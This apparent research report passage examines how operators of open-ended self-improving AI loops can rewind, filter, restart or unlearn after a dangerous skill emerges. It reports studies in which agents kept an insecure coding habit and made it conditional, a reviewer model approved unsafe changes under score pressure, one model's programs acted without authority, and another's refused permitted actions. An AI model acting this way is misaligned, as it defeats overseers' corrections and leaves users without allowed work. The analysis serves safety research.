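Operators can also return the environment generator to an earlier state on its own and keep the agents that the loop has found since. The difficulty is that most generators adapt to the agents in training. If $G_t$ is the generator's state at iteration $t$ and $A_t$ is the set of agents, then

$$G_{t+1}=F(G_t,A_t)$$

where $F$ is the generator's update rule, usually with some randomness. Restoring the generator from iteration 150 next to agents from iteration 200 creates a combination that never existed in the original run. The old generator then starts adapting to the newer agents, which may lead it back to the tasks the operators removed. How soon that happens, and what the operators need to have saved, depends on the kind of generator.

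### Fixed task sets and scored buffers

The DGM tests its agents on fixed benchmarks, so an old snapshot contains the same tasks as a new one. If one of those tasks rewards the dangerous skill, rolling back won't remove that task, so the operators have to replace it.

Other loops keep a buffer of levels, which are individual instances of an environment, such as one particular maze. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, describe a widely used method (PLR) for choosing among them. Its saved state is a list of the levels the agent has seen, a score for each, the episode in which the agent last played each one, and a count of all episodes so far. The score measures how badly the agent mispredicted its own reward on the level, since a large error suggests that it still has something to learn there. PLR replays level $i$ with probability

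$$P_i=(1-\rho)\,\frac{r_i^{-1/\beta}}{\sum_j r_j^{-1/\beta}}+\rho\,\frac{c-C_i}{\sum_j (c-C_j)}$$

where $r_i$ is the level's rank by score, $\beta$ sets how much rank matters, $c$ is the episode count, $C_i$ is the episode in which the agent last played the level, and $\rho$ is the weight given to levels it hasn't played for a while.

Rewinding the buffer restores old levels and their old scores. But each score reflects the agent that last played the level, and PLR overwrites it when a newer agent replays the level. Suppose $\beta=1$, $\rho=0$, and a restored buffer holds four levels. The level that rewards the dangerous skill ranks last, because the old agent always failed there and correctly predicted that it would. PLR picks this level 12% of the time. If the operators have kept an agent that sometimes succeeds on it, that agent's prediction errors there will be large. After one replay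 the level could rank first, and PLR would then pick it 48% of the time.

An agent that has fully mastered the skill would predict its success correctly, so the level would score low again. PLR would then favour levels at the edge of that agent's ability, and some of those may require more of the same skill.

The operators also have to restore the episode count. Suppose the agent last played two restored levels at episodes 5,000 and 5,900. If the count is reset to 6,000, the older level is ten times as stale as the newer one. If the count stays at 10,000, the older level is only 1.2 times as stale, so the restored generator behaves differently from the original.

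*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) points out that PLR selects levels but does not create them. A simulator supplies new ones. If its supply is limited, as with the 200 training levels that Jiang and colleagues used for each game in one benchmark, the loop will eventually repeat every level. An endless simulator may never repeat a level, but the scoring rule will still favour similar ones. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) use the same replay rule in more recent methods, so restored scores would go out of date there too.

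*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which also makes new levels by editing stored ones. It keeps levels with high regret, an estimate of how far the agent falls short of the best possible result. In one experiment, it started from empty rooms and built mazes by adding and removing blocks at random. An earlier copy of its buffer contains simpler levels, but the search can quickly return to complex ones. ACCEL relies on the assumption that levels a small edit apart have similar regret, so one surviving level close to the deleted ones could produce a batch of them. On courses for a simulated two-legged walker, ACCEL reached about the same complexity as POET using less than 0.05% as many training samples.

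### Tasks that exchange agents

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) pairs each obstacle course with its own agent, a small neural network that controls a walker. A course is a short list of numbers, such as the range of its gap widths and stump heights, plus a random seed that fixes the exact layout. To make a new course, POET changes some of an existing course's numbers and copies that course's agent. It admits the new course only if the agent scores between 50 and 300, which rules out courses that are too hard or too easy, and it gives priority to courses that differ most from earlier ones. When the list of active courses is full, POET removes the oldest.

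The saved state consists of the active courses, with their seeds and agents, and an archive of past courses that POET uses to measure the novelty of new ones. Restoring all of it brings back the old agents along with the old courses. If operators restore only the courses, they must decide which newer agent to put on each, and a skill learned on one course may by then have spread to agents on many others. This can happen because POET regularly tests each course with the agents from all the others and replaces the resident agent if another does better. Three runs made 18,894, 19,014 and 18,798 replacement attempts, of which 53.62%, 49.26% and 48.89% succeeded, giving more than 9,000 replacements per run. Tracing a skill through these replacements requires the same record of descent as a lineage rollback.

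A skill can outlast the task that taught it. In one POET run, an agent on flat ground learned to move forward in a crouch. At iteration 400, POET created a version of the course with small stumps, where a copy of the agent gradually learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, this standing agent replaced the crouching one on flat ground, even though there was nothing to jump over. It eventually scored 349 there, while the crouching gait reached 309 with the same amount of training. If the operators had deleted the stump course at iteration 1,200, the standing gait would have survived on flat ground.

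A task must exist before an agent can learn from it, so the tasks that taught a skill are often older than the skill. In the same example, rewinding to iteration 1,000 would have undone the standing gait's spread to flat ground but kept the stump course. To remove the course, the operators would have had to rewind the generator to before iteration 400.

The admission rule could also bring removed courses back. If the operators restore old courses but keep skilled agents, courses that were once too hard may score above 50 and qualify immediately. Restoring the archive of past courses would make this worse, because the removed courses would count as new again, as a deleted behaviour does in novelty search. The operators could avoid that by rewinding only the active courses, but this protection is weak because novelty only sets the order in which POET considers courses that already meet the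 score limits.

### Adversaries and language models as generators

In some loops the generator is itself a trained network. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, describe PAIRED, which trains three networks together. The adversary designs levels, the protagonist is the agent the developers want to train, and the antagonist is a second agent that plays the same levels. The adversary earns the difference between their results:

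$$\text{regret}=U(\text{antagonist})-U(\text{protagonist})$$

The environment generator gets no reward for an impossible level, because both agents fail. It gets the most reward for levels that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't.

Operators therefore have to save all three networks. Suppose they restore a clean protagonist and an early adversary but overlook the antagonist, which has the dangerous skill. On a level that needs the skill, the antagonist scores 0.9 and the protagonist 0.1, for a regret of 0.8. On an ordinary level, they score 0.9 and 0.8, for a regret of 0.1. The adversary earns eight times as much for designing levels that need the skill, and the protagonist can reduce its regret on them by relearning it. If the operators also restore a clean antagonist, the adversary earns nothing for those levels until one of the agents rediscovers the skill. Even then, the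 skill may take a while to return, since *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* describes PAIRED's generator as slow to adapt.

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to write the tasks. An archive stores each task as a description and a program, and records whether an agent learned it. The generator picks a task from the archive at random, retrieves the ones most similar to it, and gives them to a language model as examples. The model proposes a new task that should be interesting and neither too easy nor too hard. Another model turns the proposal into code, and a further check compares the new task with similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly new.

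Rewinding the archive removes the later tasks and their results, including the record of which ones failed. It doesn't change the language model, which learned what counts as interesting from human text. If the model generated a task at iteration 160 about getting past a locked gate, it could easily generate a similar one after the rewind.

Operators might try keeping the unwanted tasks in the archive so that the novelty check rejects similar ones. But OMNI-EPIC also gives the proposing model examples from that archive, so operators would have to exclude the unwanted tasks from those examples, just as they would keep a list of forbidden skills out of the DGM's logs.

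The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two newer generators that learn from what their agents do. WebRL (2025) builds training tasks from an agent's failed attempts to use websites, and Tool-R0 (2026) trains a task generator and a tool-using solver against each other. An earlier WebRL state would contain fewer recorded failures, but new failures of the same kind would produce similar tasks again. In Tool-R0, the operators would need to restore the generator and the solver from the same date, for much the same reason as in PAIRED.

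In self-play with a single network, the generator can't be rewound without also rewinding the solver. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one language model sets and solves programming tasks. It fills three buffers with starting tasks, then writes new ones after looking at examples from the buffers. The saved state is the buffers plus the model's weights. Restoring only the buffers leaves a task-setter that training has already changed, while restoring the weights rolls back the solver too. A restored model would start with the same abilities and training rule as before, so it could develop in a similar direction.

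### When the tasks are clean but the agents are not

*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of what happens to agents that already have an unwanted skill if the operators succeed in returning the generator to harmless tasks. Roesner and Kohno worked with three self-modifying coding systems: the DGM, its successor Hyperagents, and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA). Faulty tasks had taught agents in each system an insecure coding habit, which the agents wrote into their own tools or instructions. The underlying language models did not change.

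Roesner and Kohno took one agent with the habit from each system and continued its evolution on four different sets of tasks, for about ten generations in the DGM, four in SICA and five in Hyperagents. They had each resulting agent solve ten ordinary programming tasks three times and counted the solutions that showed the habit.

| Tasks during further evolution | DGM (modified) | SICA | Hyperagents |
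|---|---|---|---|
| The faulty tasks again | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Clean versions of those tasks | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| General security tasks, plus one on the relevant weakness | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Tasks designed with knowledge of the fault | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Clean tasks made practically no difference. They neither rewarded nor penalised the habit, so agents that kept it scored as well as before. A dangerous skill that doesn't lower an agent's score on the restored tasks could survive in the same way. One that used up resources or interfered with the tasks might disappear, but the experiment did not test this.

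The general security tasks, by contrast, failed because the added task lacked the cues that usually set off the habit, so agents often passed it without changing anything. SICA's agent got a perfect score on this set and still showed the habit in all 30 solutions afterwards.

Tasks that specifically penalised the habit worked much better, but only Hyperagents deleted the instruction that caused it. SICA's agent rewrote its instruction to apply only in certain circumstances. The DGM's agent wrote a second, safe tool but kept the unsafe one, which it still used in 8 of the 30 solutions. Even when the count of the habit falls to zero, therefore, the agent may still have the instruction or tool behind it, and later tasks could bring that back into use.

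These numbers come from one agent per system, continued once on each set of tasks, so they measure how consistently those particular agents kept the habit, not how often other agents would lose it. Roesner and Kohno also had to change the DGM's standard instructions, which call for general improvements and discourage fixes aimed at particular tasks, before its agents would pick up the habit. The DGM column therefore provides little evidence about the unmodified system.

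Returning to different tasks may not hide the habit either. Agents from all three systems showed it in 10 to 15 of every 15 solutions to a separate set of problems, in which the relevant operation was only a small part of a larger job.

### When the agents are clean but the tasks are not

Operators could instead delete the dangerous agents and leave the generator alone. The surviving agents would then face the tasks that rewarded the skill. Roesner and Kohno's initial runs illustrate the risk, because each began with an agent that didn't have the habit.

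| System | Runs on faulty tasks that developed the habit | Runs on clean tasks that developed it |
|---|---|---|
| DGM (modified) | 2 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| SICA | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Hyperagents | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Total | 7 of 11 | 0 of 8 |

When the habit appeared, it appeared quickly. One SICA run had it by the first generation and another by the second, and the two Hyperagents runs had it by the second and third. The choice of language model also mattered. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, neither of two runs of the modified DGM developed the habit, but all three runs in the other systems did. Neither of two DGM runs with gpt-oss-120b developed it.

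The operators' position could be worse than these figures suggest, because the experiment used new agents, whereas agents that survive a clean-up may still carry stepping stones towards the skill. Some generators would also push a cleaned agent to relearn the skill. The agent will fail tasks that need it, and a generator such as WebRL turns failures into further practice tasks. With PLR, the effect depends on how much the agent can still do. PLR gives a low score to a level that the agent always fails, because the agent predicts the failure correctly. If the clean-up left the agent partly able to complete the level, its results will vary and PLR will pick the level more often.

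But a skill that arose from one lucky mutation, on tasks that rewarded it only slightly, might not return for a long time even if the tasks stay. Operators would learn how much the tasks contribute by replaying the cleaned agents on both the old and the restored tasks.

### Replacing or filtering tasks

A rewind removes tasks by date, which is a poor guide to whether they reward the skill. Some of the tasks that taught the skill will be older than the snapshot, and most of the newer tasks are probably harmless. Operators can instead remove only the tasks that reward the skill and block similar ones as the generator invents them, which a one-time rewind does not do.

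Several generators already screen new tasks, and a filter could be added at that step. POET tests every new course against its score limits, and OMNI-EPIC checks each task for novelty. Absolute Zero runs each proposed program and checks it for valid syntax, safety and consistent output before storing it. In ACCEL, a filter would have to cover edited levels as well as the originals, because a single edit could turn a harmless level into one the operators had banned.

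Deciding what to block is harder, because a task's description may not reveal the skill it teaches. Nobody would have predicted from the numbers describing POET's stump course that training on it would improve an agent's gait on flat ground. Similarly, a file-retrieval task could reward an agent for breaking into the computer that holds the file.

One way round this is to judge tasks by results. The operators could run the dangerous agent and a similar clean one, such as its parent, on every stored task $\lambda$ in a sealed environment, and calculate

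$$a(\lambda)=U_\lambda(\text{dangerous agent})-U_\lambda(\text{clean agent})$$

Tasks with a high $a$ may reward the skill. This measure is PAIRED's regret, but the operators would use it to mark tasks for removal. The two agents may differ in other ways, so the operators would still need to check how the dangerous agent earned its advantage. The comparison would also miss tasks that teach only part of the skill.

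Suppose a generator holds 1,000 tasks at iteration 200, and 20 of them reward the dangerous skill. The snapshot from iteration 150 contains 700 of these tasks, including 8 of the 20. A filter removes 80% of the tasks that reward the skill and 5% of the harmless ones.

| Method | Tasks left that reward the skill | Harmless tasks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Rewind to iteration 150 | 8 | 288 |
| Filter the current tasks | 4 | 49 |
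| Rewind, then filter | about 2 | about 323 |

With these numbers, filtering removes more of the harmful tasks and loses far fewer of the others. But a filter that caught only half of the harmful tasks would leave 10, two more than the rewind. The operators also need to estimate how many harmful tasks the filter missed, for example by adding known harmful tasks and counting how many it catches.

If the filter is a language model, pressure to do well on the tasks can sway its judgement. Roesner and Kohno added a security reviewer to SICA and instructed it to veto unsafe changes to the agent. In the first generation, the reviewer approved the insecure habit, partly because agents would fail the tests without it, and the habit then appeared in half of the test solutions. In the next generation, the reviewer objected, and all the solutions were safe. This was a single trial, and the reviewer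 was judging changes to an agent, but a model that judges tasks could make the same mistake if it sees the scores. It would be safer to give the model the task and a description of the banned skill without telling it how much the task helps.

Deleting tasks only removes the reward for the skill, and Roesner and Kohno's agents kept their habit without a reward. Operators who want to keep their agents also need replacement tasks on which using the skill lowers the score. This is easier than searching for an unknown fault because the tripwire has already identified the skill. But operators may not know what triggers the skill, and the general security tasks failed for that reason. Agents could also learn to avoid the skill only on tasks that resemble the replacements, much as SICA's agent made its instruction conditional. No known published study has tested task filtering in a loop whose archive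 already held a dangerous skill.

### The curriculum that a rewind discards

Tasks that a generator produced over a long run can be hard to recreate by hand. Wang and colleagues first tried training new agents directly on three courses that POET had created and solved, each with a single type of obstacle (gaps, rough ground or stumps). An agent needs a score of 230 to count as having solved a course, but the best scores over five attempts on each were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. Most of these agents stopped in front of a difficult obstacle to avoid falling.

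The experimenters then built step-by-step curricula for courses that POET had produced in runs where it could combine all three types of obstacle. Each curriculum began on flat ground and gradually enlarged the obstacles until they matched the target course. It used as much training as POET had spent on that course and its ancestors. The curricula often worked for the easiest group of targets but fell well short on the two harder groups. POET itself solved none of the hardest group when the experimenters stopped agents from moving between courses. The agents seem to have needed skills from courses that were not on the direct path to the target.

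The targets were all courses that POET had already solved, which favours POET in a comparison of methods. But operators who have rewound a generator also want to recover particular abilities that the loop has already produced, and a simple replacement curriculum may not restore those abilities.

A POET course is stored as a few numbers and a seed, so the operators can keep all the removed courses and readmit the harmless ones later. Retraining the agents takes longer. POET needed an average of 2,178 iterations to solve one of its hardest courses after creating it, or about 21 hours at the pace of the full runs on 256 processor cores. If the operators keep the agents and rewind only the courses, they avoid retraining but may run short of suitable tasks. POET rejects any new course on which the agent scores above 300, and both gaits in the earlier example exceeded that on flat ground. A generator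 restored to its first course might therefore reject many slightly harder ones as too easy.

If a dangerous skill depended on a long, indirect series of tasks, rolling back to before the series began could delay the skill's return much longer than removing only the final task. A long delay is more likely for networks that start from random weights, as POET's do, than for agents built on a language model, which may have most of the skill before their first task.

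## Restarting the loop

Operators can restart a loop in three ways. In a plain restart, they go back to the first agent and run the loop again unchanged. In a modified restart, they also go back to the first agent, but change the tasks, the selection rule or the variation operator. In a seeded restart, they start the new archive with a few old entries that have passed a hazard test.

A plain restart repeats a process that has already produced the dangerous skill. This makes sense if the skill arose by a rare accident, but if most runs would produce it, restarting only delays its return.

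### What survives a restart

| | Plain restart | Modified restart | Seeded restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model (the language model that the agents call) | Same | Same, unless the operators replace it | Same |
| Tasks and scoring rule | Same | Same, unless the operators change them | Same |
| Prompts | Original versions | Original or rewritten versions | Original versions, plus any prompts inside the old entries |
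| Old entries | None | None | The chosen few |
| Logs and notes | Whatever the operators fail to wipe | Whatever the operators fail to wipe | The same, plus notes inside the old entries |
| What the operators have learned | All of it | All of it | All of it |

The row for logs and notes is easy to get wrong because some loops store a lot outside the archive. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) describes a system in which one frozen model repeatedly rewrites the harness around it. The system keeps a file of lessons from past rounds and a graph of saved versions, with the model's reasons for keeping each one. The model can also rewrite the code that directs the search. If operators deleted only the saved versions, the new run would begin with the old run's lessons and search strategy.

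In the DGM, a plain restart resets only part of the variation operator. Each parent edits its own code, so discarding the agents also discards any better editing tools they gained during the run. The language models and the step in which o1 proposes a change stay the same, because the loop can't alter them. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the DGM's successor, which can also change how it comes up with proposals. Each of its agents has one part that solves tasks and another that rewrites agents, and the rewriting part can edit itself. A plain restart therefore undoes everything the loop has changed about how it makes new agents. But the rewriting part can also read the whole archive and all earlier test results, so the people running the loop have to move those files out of its reach.

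The operators will want to keep only what they have learned. They know which skill to look for, so they can test for it from the first iteration and shorten the detection lag.

### Accident or regular discovery

Let $p$ be the share of fresh runs that would find the skill within a given number of iterations. One contaminated run shows only that $p$ is above zero. If three restarts all stay clean, the operators can be 95% confident only that $p$ is below about 63%, because $(1-0.63)^3$ is about 5%. They would need 59 clean runs in a row to rule out a $p$ above 5% with the same confidence. Developers of AI loops can rarely run that many replays, although biologists can.

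The largest set of comparable runs comes from the permission experiment by Zhang, Wang and colleagues. Three language models optimised programs that were correct at the start, in 72 runs, and the experimenters fully tested every new version. After four generations, the experimenters introduced a new permission rule. Of GPT-5.6 Sol's 24 programs, 22 depended on an assumption that the rule broke, and these programs acted without authority. Qwen3 Coder's programs all stayed correct, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's tended to refuse actions that were allowed.

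A plain restart would almost certainly have brought the flaw back with GPT-5.6 Sol, but with Qwen3 Coder it might never have appeared at all. The flaw was also easy to reach, since it took at most four generations and the model had been asked to make the programs cheaper or clearer. A skill that first appears at iteration 160 may depend much more on chance.

The same study shows that going back to the start stops a common failure from being passed on but doesn't prevent new cases of it. On tasks about user consent, the experimenters followed 72 lineages in which the model always edited the current program and 72 in which it always edited the original. Failures arose in similar numbers of lineages in both groups, but 90.3% of the final programs were safe when the model worked from the original, compared with 33.3% when it worked from the current version.

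There are far fewer repeat runs of loops that evolve whole agents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues made three repeat runs of the DGM on Polyglot, which averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. That standard deviation is only a rough estimate, and if the scores follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 14.5 points. Similar scores also don't mean that the runs made the same discoveries, because two agents could both solve 40% of the tasks with different tools.

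A reanalysis of the DGM's public logs gives some reason to think that chance matters a lot. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He (2026) simulated the SWE-bench run 2,000 times, using edits that on average neither helped nor harmed and the DGM's own rules for selecting among the results. The best agent's median score was 51%, close to the real run's 50%, and 90% of the simulated runs ended between 37% and 65%. The simulation used measurements from the run it was meant to explain, so it shows that luck and selection could have produced the result but doesn't rule out other causes.

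The logs also show that early in the SWE-bench run, o1 read about three different failures, from two software repositories and two parent agents, and each time proposed letting the agent change a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. Across 145 edits in six runs, Rong He found no sign that an edit was especially likely to fix the failure that prompted it. The edits fixed 12 of those failures, and about 16 would be expected by chance. A model that makes the same proposal whatever it reads will probably make it again after a restart.

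The three matching proposals all came from one run, so they don't show how often separate runs produce the same proposals. They do suggest an easy check, which is to search the operator's logs for the dangerous skill and its components. If the model proposed them several times in unrelated lineages, a plain restart is a poor choice. A single proposal may mean the skill was an accident, although one run is weak evidence of that.

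*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) compared the behaviour of separate runs. It used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs fight for control of a simulated computer's memory. In each round, the loop evolved a new program to defeat all the earlier ones. Over many rounds, programs from independent runs behaved more and more alike and became better all-round players against human-written opponents not used in training.

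The programs seem to have converged because the game kept rewarding the same general strategy. A dangerous skill that helps with many tasks is therefore more likely to recur than one that helps with a single odd task. Operators could also underestimate $p$ if they compare runs before they have converged. But programs can behave alike overall without sharing any particular trick.

Other successors of the DGM add little. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited how many independent runs of the Mendel Gödel Machine they could report, so the variation between restarts is uncertain.

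### Changing the loop before running it again

If most runs would find the skill, the operators need to change whatever leads the loop to it. If the tasks are the cause, replacing them can work. In Roesner and Kohno's initial runs, the insecure habit developed only on faulty tasks. If the skill comes from the language model, the operators can rewrite the prompts, choose another model or try to remove the knowledge from the current one.

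Rewriting a prompt may do little. In another of Rong He's experiments, a small model, Qwen3-4B, answered questions by following a short set of instructions, then revised the instructions after seeing a mistake. One bad instruction was to write counts in words, so correct answers such as "5" became "five" and failed. In 11 attempts, the model never got rid of the rule's effects. The prompt had told it to keep the formatting rules. When a new prompt lifted that restriction, the model still succeeded in only 1 of 11 attempts.

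Giving the model a specific goal may work better, though the evidence is weak. In some attempts, the DGM's instructions were to reduce the number of tasks on which its agents submitted no code change. Of these 25 attempts, 8 produced a working agent that had improved on the problem, compared with 22 of 101 attempts with other instructions. The difference could easily be chance.

Changing the model has a larger effect, as the permission experiment showed, but a model that can't produce the dangerous skill may also fail to produce useful ones. In Zhou's system, rewriting the harness raised the score on one set of text-based games by 39.3 points, but not on NetHack, a much harder game that was beyond the underlying model's ability.

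Changes to the rest of the variation operator can also reduce agents' performance. The people running the loop might want to stop agents from learning across lineages so that a skill is easier to trace. When Liu and colleagues turned off this kind of learning, their best agent solved 74.6% of 60 Polyglot tasks instead of 93.2%. Each figure comes from a single run, so part of the gap may be due to chance.

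Chance also makes a modified restart hard to judge. If the skill doesn't return, the change may have worked, or the first run may have produced the skill by chance. Operators can tell which only by repeating the unmodified loop as a control.

### What a full run costs

Published costs exist for the DGM, the Mendel Gödel Machine and the Huxley–Gödel Machine, an earlier system that the Mendel version extends.

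| System | Benchmark | Length of run | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | SWE-bench | 80 iterations | About $22,000 and two weeks |
| DGM without an archive, or without self-improvement | SWE-bench | 80 iterations | About $10,000 each |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | SWE-bench | 200 evaluations, 24 edits | 96 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Polyglot | 200 evaluations, 24 edits | 40 hours on eight H100 chips |
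| Huxley–Gödel Machine | SWE-bench | 200 evaluations, 24 edits | 93 hours on eight H100 chips |
| Huxley–Gödel Machine | Polyglot | 200 evaluations, 24 edits | 44 hours on eight H100 chips |

The DGM's SWE-bench run averaged $275 and a little over four hours per iteration. At that rate, operators who found a dangerous skill at iteration 200 and restarted from the first agent would lose about $55,000 and five weeks of work. If they restored a snapshot from iteration 150 instead, they would lose about $14,000 and nine days. These figures are rough because they are based on prices for an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and better agents often cost more to run.

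Measuring $p$ directly would cost far more. Showing that it is below 5% would take 59 clean runs, which would cost about $1.3 million for the DGM on SWE-bench. Cheaper tasks and models would reduce that cost. Zhang, Hu and colleagues estimate that testing one agent on 60 tasks costs $350 on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $5 on Polyglot with o3-mini. But runs with a cheaper model might produce the skill more or less often than runs with the model the operators intend to use.

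A developer who pays for a new run may not get agents as good as the old ones. In Rong He's simulation, about half the runs ended with a better agent than the DGM's actual best, and some ended with a far worse one.

### Starting from vetted entries

A seeded restart is a compromise that saves some of the earlier work. The DGM's best SWE-bench agent solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks without further search, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. An old agent can also stay useful if the operators change the foundation model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the best agent solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks and the first agent solved 19.0%. But the benefit varies. With the same replacement model, the best agent from the Polyglot run scored only 1.2 points higher than the first agent.

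Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found that agents can also carry over better ways of searching. They evolved agents to review papers and design rewards for robots, then used those agents to start a new search for agents that grade maths Olympiad solutions. Nearly all the benefit came from the part that rewrites agents, which had gained features such as a lasting memory and a record of past performance.

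If the rewriting part's habits helped produce the dangerous skill, a seeded restart brings them back, and vetting the agent by testing how it performs tasks wouldn't reveal them. Operators could pair the old task-solving part with the original rewriting part, but in a new domain they would lose most of the benefit of seeding.

Old entries can also be harder to fix than the original program. Zhang, Wang and colleagues took 42 programs that had failed a safety test and gave three models six generations to repair them. At the end, 14 were still unsafe when the models had edited the failed programs, compared with 1 when they had edited the original program. Most of the difference came from Qwen3 Coder, while Devstral 2 repaired its programs from either starting point.

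In a seeded restart, operators would leave out entries known to be dangerous, but an entry can pass the tests and still be dangerous. GPT-5.6 Sol's 22 unsafe programs had passed every test in use before the permission rule changed, while the untouched original programs stayed correct under the new rule. A stepping stone to a dangerous skill is even harder to catch, because it passes any test designed to detect only the finished skill.

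Reading an agent's code can't replace running it. In Core War, Kumar and colleagues found that small changes to a program could completely change the outcome of a battle. A simple statistical model given only the code explained 46% of the variation in how well programs did against a range of opponents. Agents built on a language model have longer code, and their behavior also depends on the model, so their code probably reveals less.

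The earlier example of an archive with 200 entries shows how much the choice of seeds matters. Five entries have the skill. The other 195 pass the hazard test, but 30 of them are one step away from the skill. If the operators pick 10 seeds at random from those 195, an average of 1.5 will be one step away, and there is an 82% chance that at least one will be.

The new archive is much smaller, but about 15% of its entries are still one step away from the skill, as before. If children inherit their parents' components, that share stays about the same on average as the archive grows. If a child of such an entry still has a 1% chance of gaining the skill, the skill has roughly a one-in-four chance of returning over 200 iterations. Pruning only the five dangerous entries gave a 26% chance. The operators would have discarded 185 harmless-looking entries for almost no gain in safety.

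Now suppose they first remove 80% of the one-step entries. Only 6 of the remaining 171 are then one step away, and the chance of return falls to about 6%. Screening out stepping stones therefore matters much more than keeping the number of seeds small, though both estimates leave out the chance that the language model writes the skill unaided. Choosing the best-scoring entries as seeds could increase the chance of return, because a tool that brings an agent close to the dangerous skill may also raise the agent's score.

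Operators can improve the odds by choosing older entries, ideally from before the skill became likely. They can also keep individual improvements instead of whole agents. The DGM's useful discoveries included viewing files by line, replacing a specific piece of text, and making several attempts at a task before choosing the best. A programmer could rewrite features like these by hand and add them to the first agent, which would bring back much less unexamined code. However, the programmer would have to leave out improvements too complicated for a person to understand.

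## When the skill sits in network weights

The Darwin Gödel Machine stores each agent as a separate program, so operators can delete one and keep the rest. Other loops store what they learn in the weights of a neural network, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Absolute Zero, for example, stores every skill in the weights of a single language model.

Each rollback has a rough counterpart in such a loop.

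| Rollback of an archive | Counterpart in a network | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Prune an entry | Unlearning, which is further training to remove the skill | The skill has no weights of its own, so the training affects other skills and may only hide this one |
| Roll back a lineage | Return to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights | All later learning disappears, harmless or not |
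| Rewind the environment generator | Continue training on different tasks | The old tasks have already changed the weights |
| Restart the loop | Train a new network on filtered data | The operators have to repeat the original training as well as the loop |

Most of these failures happen because a network has no separable entries. Each training step changes many weights slightly, and the same weights serve many skills. POET is an easier case because operators can delete the whole network for a single obstacle course.

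Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way to train a large model, is a partial exception. It freezes the original weights $W_0$ and trains a small add-on, so that a layer uses

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices, $r$ (the rank) is their width, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Operators can detach the add-on and get the original model back exactly. If a loop trained a separate add-on for each skill, they could prune one. An add-on that has absorbed everything since the first iteration is as hard to take apart as a full network.

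### Unlearning and relearning

To unlearn a skill, developers prepare a forget set, which demonstrates the skill, and a retain set, which demonstrates what the model should keep. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, compared three common methods:

- Gradient difference minimises $-L_{\text{forget}}+L_{\text{retain}}$, where each $L$ is the model's prediction error on that set. The model gets worse at the forget examples while staying accurate on the others.
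- Maximising entropy trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over all possible continuations of a forget example.
- Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the model's internal activity on forget examples in a random direction and holds its activity on retain examples close to the original.

These methods can suppress a skill almost completely, but a little further training on the forgotten material usually brings it back.

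Lee and colleagues tested whether a better unlearning target would solve the problem. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's predictions in both languages until the two models' predictions were nearly identical, so its outputs looked like those of a model that had never learned Korean. When they then trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. A network that started from random weights and copied the same oracle learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. They found the same pattern in arithmetic when they trained a model to forget multiplication and division.

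The traces of Korean must therefore have been in the weights, where testing the outputs couldn't reveal them. Unlearning rewards any change that produces the right outputs, and blocking an existing skill probably takes a smaller change than dismantling it. The *Pseudomonas* bacteria had likewise lost only the switch for their flagella.

Further training can undo unlearning even if the training data doesn't cover the forgotten subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suppressed a model's knowledge of hazardous biology with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles the model's internal activity on a chosen topic. They then trained the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles, and the suppression quickly stopped working. An open-ended loop that resumes after unlearning keeps training the network on new tasks, so the skill could return even if none of those tasks rewards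 it.

### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh network

The random-weights network in the Korean experiment suggests a remedy, which is to remove the skill from the original network by unlearning and then train a new network to copy it. This is called distillation, and the two networks are called the teacher and the student. Lee and colleagues applied each of the three unlearning methods to a model and distilled the result into a network with random weights. All the students relearned the removed skill more slowly than their teachers, and some were almost as slow as a model that had never been trained on the material.

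The quality of the teacher's unlearning still affected how well the student resisted relearning. On arithmetic, the teacher unlearned by maximising entropy kept 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and fell to 1.3% on multiplication and division. The teacher unlearned with RMU scored 62% on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division, and its student resisted relearning less well.

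Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. Their method, UNDO, starts the student from

$$\theta_{\text{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

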